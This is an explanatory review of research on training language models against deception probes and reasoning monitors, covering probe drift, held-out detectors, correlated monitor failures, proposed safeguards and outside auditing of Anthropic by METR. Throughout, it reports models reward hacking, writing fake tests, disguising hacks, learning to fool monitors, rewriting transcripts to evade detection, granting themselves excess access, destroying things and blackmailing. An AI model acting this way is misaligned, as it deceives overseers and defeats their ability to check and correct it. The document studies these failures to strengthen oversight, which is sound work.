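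In an online discussion of the coding experiments, one of that study's authors replied that they think both projects observed the same phenomenon, but disagreed that models specifically learn to fool the probe. On this account, reinforcement learning leads the model to produce hacks and then trains it on them, and the model stops treating hacking as deceptive. The probe's score falls because it measures deception.

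To test this, the author gave models a 20-question quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable, and measured drift at layer 22. The author also fine-tuned the starting model on examples of hacks, without reinforcement learning or a probe.

| Training | Drift at layer 22 | Quiz answers that endorse overriding |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
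| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on hacks by models that evaded the probe | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on hacks the starting model wrote when prompted to be sneaky | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

Fine-tuning on the text alone (fourth row) reproduced all of the drift, as expected from the derivation above, since a penalty can act only through the text it selects. If these figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the drift under a penalty (0.17 of 0.25) also occurs without one (second row). Keeping a probe out of the reward and using it only for monitoring therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate.

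In the same table, drift and endorsement were both higher with the penalty than without it, and the text in the fourth row came from models that had evaded a probe. The author suggests that these hacks were sneakier. In one example, a model trained with the penalty wrote a fake test that printed plausible output, while a model trained without it left a comment admitting that its code was a placeholder. In the earlier study, the effect was about equal with and without a probe, and the author thinks model size might explain the difference.

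The quiz is weak evidence by itself. If the 20 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as 6 to 10 about one time in three, and a change at least as large as 6 to 14 about one time in 40. The model's endorsement of a practice in a quiz may also have little to do with how it represents that practice while writing code.

The two sides also interpret the layer results differently. Drift was greatest at layer 22, the penalised layer, which looks like evasion aimed at the probe. The reply points out that the researchers chose that layer because the probe worked best there, so a change in what the model classifies as deceptive should show up most strongly there anyway. In the reply's tests, layer 27 shifted a lot even though it was not monitored, and by similar amounts in models never trained with a probe. This is hard to reconcile with the slight rise that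 Wong and colleagues found at layer 27, though differences in the texts used might explain the discrepancy.

The run in which the model never hacked is stronger evidence against the reply. Its activations drifted by about −0.2, and the probe lost nearly half of its ability to catch known hacks. Because the model never hacked, it can't have learned from its own hacks that hacking is acceptable. Similarly, the in-domain probe on new seeds had the largest drift of any ordinary condition, in runs where hacking did not break out. A penalty therefore seems able to cause drift without changing whether the model treats hacking as acceptable. But the first case is a single run, and how the penalty causes drift is still unclear.

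Screening provides little evidence against the reply. Some screened models learned to hack without showing drift, but they learned mainly from hacks that the probe already scored near zero, so the scores had little room to fall. The reply avoids this problem by measuring drift on a fixed set of hacks.

Three experiments would help to settle the matter:

- Apply the penalty at layer 18 or 27 instead of 22. If the drift moves with the penalty, the model is probably adapting to the probe. If it remains greatest at layer 22, a general change in how the model represents hacking is more likely.
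- Replace the probe with a simulated monitor that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes at random, then measure drift on the same fixed hacks. The reply predicts about equal drift whenever the model has learned from about equally many hacks of the same kind. Evasion aimed at the probe predicts more drift with the real one.
- Remove the loophole and train with a probe penalty anyway, over many seeds. With no hacks to learn from, any drift beyond that in unpenalised runs would have to come from the penalty.

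The right response depends on what causes the drift. If a model learns to treat a particular cheat as legitimate, a probe for deception will miss that cheat even if the probe was never part of the reward, and the main remedy is to stop rewarding the cheat. If the penalty causes the drift, a milder use of the probe, such as screening, should help. The reply agrees with Wong and colleagues that, whatever the cause, developers should keep checking whether a monitor still works after training against it, but argues that understanding the cause would let developers design interventions that preserve monitoring.

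*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a more general method for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, which is a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that it held up in tests across different reinforcement learning pipelines. Apollo argues that current discussion of why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people who disagree some common ground. For drift, the useful measurement would be how much of the change in a probe's score comes from the penalty and how much from the reward for hacking.

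## Safeguards that keep a detector informative

Measuring drift shows a developer that a detector is failing, but the developer still has to prevent the failure or have another check ready. Most proposed safeguards limit how a detector's outputs can influence the model, and a developer can combine them.

### Repairing the environment

When a detector flags a cheat, the task that rewarded it usually has a fault, which the developer can fix instead of penalising the model. In one proposed routine, the developer plots the detector's average score during reinforcement learning and pauses the run when the score starts to climb. Engineers then find the tasks from just before the rise that the model had suddenly begun to solve, and read its attempts. If they find a loophole, they close it in every task that has it and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the cheating started.

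The main advantage of closing a loophole over penalizing its use is that the model can no longer get reward from it, however well it disguises the hack. With a penalty, the model still gets full reward for any hack that goes unpenalized.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar process. Before training, the company checks its environments for possible reward hacks and for prompts that don't match what the reward favours. These checks led to many repairs but missed some faulty environments, which Anthropic then trained on. During reinforcement learning, a monitor reads the model's attempts. In a test on varied, realistic hacks, it detected about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated the problem severe. The hacks it missed included completing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so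 confidently that the grader accepted it.

Suppose a company's environments contain 100 loopholes and engineers fix the 90 that such a monitor can detect. The monitor will then flag almost no cheating, even if the model uses all ten that remain. The model has had no incentive to disguise anything, but the engineers may stop looking for loopholes because the flag rate is low.

Some misbehaviour also doesn't come from a loophole that can be closed. When labellers prefer flattery or a convincing lie, their judgement is at fault, and fixing that means paying for better judgement.

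There is still little direct evidence on how well repair works. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, hacking fell sharply after the company fixed two bugs. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find broken or impossible tasks and to pause runs while a hack is in progress, but is still researching how much these measures help.

Developers can also add training environments to cover a gap. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added environments that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. These environments don't reward the model for completing a task, so it gains nothing by misbehaving more covertly. Goodfire's hallucination training had the same advantage. Real tasks do reward completion, however, so the good behaviour may not carry over to them.

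### Detectors kept out of training

To find the loopholes that one detector misses, a developer needs another check that training hasn't influenced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his version of the red line on this need. It requires the developer to reserve some test and not train on it or anything remotely similar, whereas Mowshowitz's rule bans all training on what interpretability tools reveal.

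A 2026 review of research on training with model internals adopts this version. Like Nanda, it holds that no type of measure should be off limits in advance. Its case for using internals depends on several conditions:

- The detector's score enters training only as a number in the reward, with no gradient passing through the detector.
- The model can easily find honest behaviour that earns a high reward.
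- The penalties for flags and for moving away from the starting model are strong enough.
- Other detectors, whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the first, remain available for validation.

The third condition comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), the study whose author disputed Wong and colleagues' explanation of drift. For all four models in the study, strong enough penalties produced honest versions that passed all the tests as often as versions trained with no incentive to cheat. Wong and colleagues' results are less reassuring, since some of their runs with strong penalties ended in models that gave useless answers.

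The fourth condition leaves open what to reserve. One participant in the debate thought written reasoning was the best candidate, ideally alongside other tests. Another replied that if developers never train on anything close to a model's thinking, it may be hard to get the model to think in an aligned way when the stakes are high.

The review also favors training on probes and using the model's reasoning only for monitoring, because a developer can always hold back other probes, whereas reasoning monitors all fail together. But reasoning is becoming less informative, so a developer should probably hold back some probes from training too.

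Anthropic compares its approach to the standard division of data into training, validation and test sets. The test set is its "outer layer" of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of deployed models. When this layer reveals a problem, engineers build a simple evaluation that recreates it, and use that evaluation as the validation set while they adjust their remedies. They take the training data from a third source. For example, Anthropic spent several months developing a remedy for blackmail by its agents, using training data very unlike the blackmail test. It has deliberately left some problems alone, such as models that report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough.

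This is more careful than adjusting a model until the detector stops flagging it, but the outer layer still influences which problems get fixed. Anthropic acknowledges this indirect effect and warns that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can cause overfitting even if nobody trains on the evaluation directly. A detector that never affected any decision would avoid this, but it would also be useless. One partial solution is for the developer to count a reserved detector as used once its result has led to a change in the model, and to rely on a fresh one for the next judgement.

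Anthropic stress-tested its monitor by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1 to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train against this monitor. It later corrected its account to say that the test covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

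Even a reserved detector can become less accurate. The spillover described in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* can weaken a reasoning monitor, and drift can weaken a probe, so developers need to keep testing both on known examples.

### Why detectors must fail independently

Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

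0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

which is 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5. The last column below is the more important one for a developer who trains against the first detector and reserves the second.

| Correlation between misses | Cases that both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |

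Training against one detector tends to leave behind the misbehaviour it misses. Suppose that detector and a second one each caught 90% of bad cases in validation, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. If the cases that remain after training resemble those the first detector missed before it, the second will catch only 45% of them. A developer who assumes it still catches 90% will greatly underestimate how much misbehaviour remains.

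A developer with 200 labelled bad cases can estimate the correlation before training. Independent detectors would both miss about 2 cases, and detectors with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 11. But this estimate covers only shared blind spots. According to the review, two detectors can also be correlated in that training against one makes both worse, and a static test can't reveal that.

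In one proposed experiment, researchers would train a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. The proposal came without results, though a research group called Aether is studying correlations between monitors.

Wong and colleagues' coding runs provide the closest measurements so far. Three judges not used in training lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge that was. Holding out a different language model as a judge would therefore have preserved little independence, at least if it were given the same instructions.

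Probes at different layers may be more independent, since drift in the probe runs was strongest at the penalised layer. However, drift only measures how scores change for the same text. If the model learns a kind of cheating that was missing from the probes' shared training examples, probes at every layer may miss it.

The design of the probe might also matter. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models directly for producing harmful text that evaded a probe. The models learned to evade probes that score each token separately, but not probes that take the highest token score or weight tokens by relevance. However, models evaded Wong and colleagues' general deception probe, which also weighted tokens by relevance. A developer who wants independent checks should probably use different kinds of evidence, for instance by combining a probe with a text monitor and a direct check of results,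 such as hidden tests.

### Keeping earlier models and refitting probes

Scoring on a frozen copy and testing for drift both require the starting model, so a developer should save it. Intermediate checkpoints also let the developer find when a problem began and restore a version from before it.

Anthropic compared a new model with an older one while training Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz. One dataset used examples in which the model had already misbehaved to teach it to report the misbehaviour, but a bug caused training to reinforce the misbehaviour too. When testers started the model's reply with harmful text, it continued in the same way about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point in its training. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from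 a point before the dataset was introduced. Without measurements from the older model, the company would have found it harder to judge whether the rate was unusual.

A forum contributor makes a stricter proposal, arguing that a model trained with interpretability tools deserves no more trust than the version before that training. Developers would have to run their evaluations on the earlier version and make it as widely available as the new one. Outsiders could then study a model that had faced no pressure to pass the detectors. But evaluations of the earlier version can't reveal behaviour that appeared later, and few companies would want to keep offering a model after training it further to make it safer.

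Refitting a probe takes much less compute than retraining a model, but it works only with the right examples. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on a coding task where the best strategy was to write the expected answer into the code. Afterwards, probes trained on general examples of deception could hardly recognise this cheat, and their AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. This happened whether the probes were fitted before the training or to the trained model. A new probe built from examples of the cheat itself reached 1.00.

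The activations therefore still contained the information, but a detector refitted on general examples did not find it. General examples are all a developer has for an unknown cheat.

Refitting a probe also won't necessarily improve a model's behaviour when the probe is part of the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically refitting the probes during training did not substantially change how often models became honest. Refitting may keep a probe accurate, but the new probe then becomes a target for the model to optimise against.

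### "Add, don't replace"

Another idea from the AI Alignment Forum, "add, don't replace", uses the detector to train a correction and leaves the original behaviour alone. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a model's attempts. Training the model against the monitor might lower that figure without improving the model's behaviour. Instead, when the monitor flags an attempt, the system asks the model to try again without misbehaving, and the developer trains only the second attempt to pass the monitor. Because training ignores the first attempt, the monitor should still flag about 5% of first attempts.

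The two attempts come from the same weights, though, so learning from the second could change the first. The developer would notice if the 5% started to fall, and could then put the correction into a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The original model would still make the first attempt, and the LoRA would be switched on only after a flag.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 40 of these. The LoRA has learned to behave well on 30 of the 40 second attempts and to fool the monitor on the other 10. Users receive 20 bad results instead of 50. The monitor is no longer a good check on second attempts, so those need a reserved detector. But the developer still sees 40 flags on first attempts and knows the underlying model hasn't improved.

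Withholding the 40 flagged attempts would let only 10 bad results through, which is safer but leaves 40 tasks undone. The method therefore suits tasks where an occasional undetected failure is tolerable. It also works only while the monitor is running, so a stolen or openly released copy of the original model would misbehave as much as before.

The proposal included no experiment, but Goodfire's work on hallucinations is close to a test of it, because only the repairs earned reward. Training on repairs changed the original answers only slightly, even though the same weights produced the answers and the repairs, and the probes still detected almost the same share of false claims. It is unknown whether this would hold for deception.

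A related suggestion is to use a second model to edit the main model's reasoning or activations until they look aligned. The developer turns this editor on only after training, so that training doesn't pressure the main model to hide its thoughts. This works only if editing the main model's thoughts also removes its bad plans, which nobody has shown.

### Training for informative reasoning

The safeguards described so far limit the pressure on a model to hide. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead tested a reward that encourages reasoning that is informative about the answer. Computing this reward requires no monitor or labels.

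The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For each prompt x, the model produces 16 rollouts, each with reasoning z and an output o. The score for rollout i is

log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [average of π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) over all 16 rollouts k]

where π(o | z, x) is the probability that the model writes output o after reasoning z. The score is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the reasoning from other rollouts. For example, if an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the score is about 2.1. If the reasoning makes no difference, it is zero. The researchers adjust the score for the output's length and cap it before adding it to the task reward.

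They tested this on three tasks a model could cheat on. In the first, a coding task, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked for a general solution. In the second, a set of hard mathematics problems, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a meaningless one. The models had 7 billion parameters, and a monitor of the same size read their reasoning.

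In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the monitor had no effect on the reward. The model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Rewarding it for satisfying the monitor made this worse. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

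Adding the new reward term while keeping the monitor in the reward prevented most of this. The model stopped cheating in the coding task and never started in the mathematics task, and the monitor stayed accurate in both. In the Lean task, cheating fell substantially but didn't disappear. This is the most worrying result for a developer, because Lean was the only one of the three tasks without an easy and reliable way to check the answers.

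The mathematics explains why the method can't guarantee success. Let Y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the output is a cheat, and let I stand for mutual information. Then

I(output; reasoning) = I(Y; reasoning) + I(output; reasoning, given Y)

with the prompt known throughout. Only the first term on the right helps the monitor, but the reward can raise either. Reasoning that reveals which variable names the code will use makes the output more predictable without showing whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues also prove that even a perfect monitor gains at most √(2 · I(Y; reasoning)) in accuracy from reading the reasoning.

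A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test for this, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and in some runs told it what the reward favoured. Its reasoning contained the answer at least twice in 3.8% of cases under the standard prompt, and in 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The average score was also about a quarter higher with the second prompt, so a model that understands the reward does seem to adapt to it. The paper nevertheless concludes that gaming was rare, because a judge found an explicit intention to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases and because, in the paper's view, the average score did not change meaningfully.

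The results also show that reasoning can look good without being honest. Another language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the mathematics task, the models that had learned to fool the monitor scored 3.27 and those with the new reward scored 3.33, so a developer could hardly have told them apart by this rating alone.

This method puts direct pressure on reasoning, so it breaks Mowshowitz's rule, although the pressure favours disclosure. It also does not help keep probes informative. A developer could use it to keep reasoning monitors useful as a reserved check, but would first need evidence that it works with larger models and longer tasks.

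### What outsiders can verify

Outside evaluators need to know which detectors influenced training, how often, and which ones the developer kept out of training. Anthropic has given unusually detailed answers, but much remains hard to check.

| Question | What Anthropic has disclosed | What is hard to check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Which detectors influenced training? | For Mythos Preview, no monitors of reasoning or activations, apart from filters on some training data and an accidental exposure of reasoning | Whether there were other accidents |
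| How often? | Estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning, by model | How often the results of monitoring led staff to change the training |
| Which were reserved? | Monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of deployed models | Whether staff adjusted a model until these results improved |

Anthropic estimated the share of Mythos Preview episodes that had exposed reasoning and were used for training at about 8% in April and 5.1% in its August report, as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August estimates for other models are 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic says it had believed that almost all such leaks were removed, but then found more. According to the commentary, Anthropic also believes that the exposure substantially damaged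 the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning.

A developer's statement about its training can be sincere but wrong, so outsiders need a way to check it. Redwood Research suggested reading 100 random samples. If 5.1% of episodes are affected, those samples have a 99.5% chance of including at least one affected episode. At 0.2%, the chance falls to 18%, and a reviewer would need about 1,500 samples to reach 95%. A program could easily search that many, but only someone with access to the training records could run it.

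Outside reviewers have often lacked such access. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them as tests. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR recommended deeper investigation of hidden misaligned reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended outside assessment to Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

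METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its statements about training against the records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

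Access has since improved. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (reported by 春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

The company can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't assess that evidence.

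Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding how a developer used its detectors. A reviewer could publish how many training episodes had rewards affected by a detector, how many models failed a reserved test before one passed, and when staff consulted that test, without explaining how the company trains its models. A reviewer with enough access could also build a detector and never show it to the developer, so nobody at the company could adjust a model to pass it.
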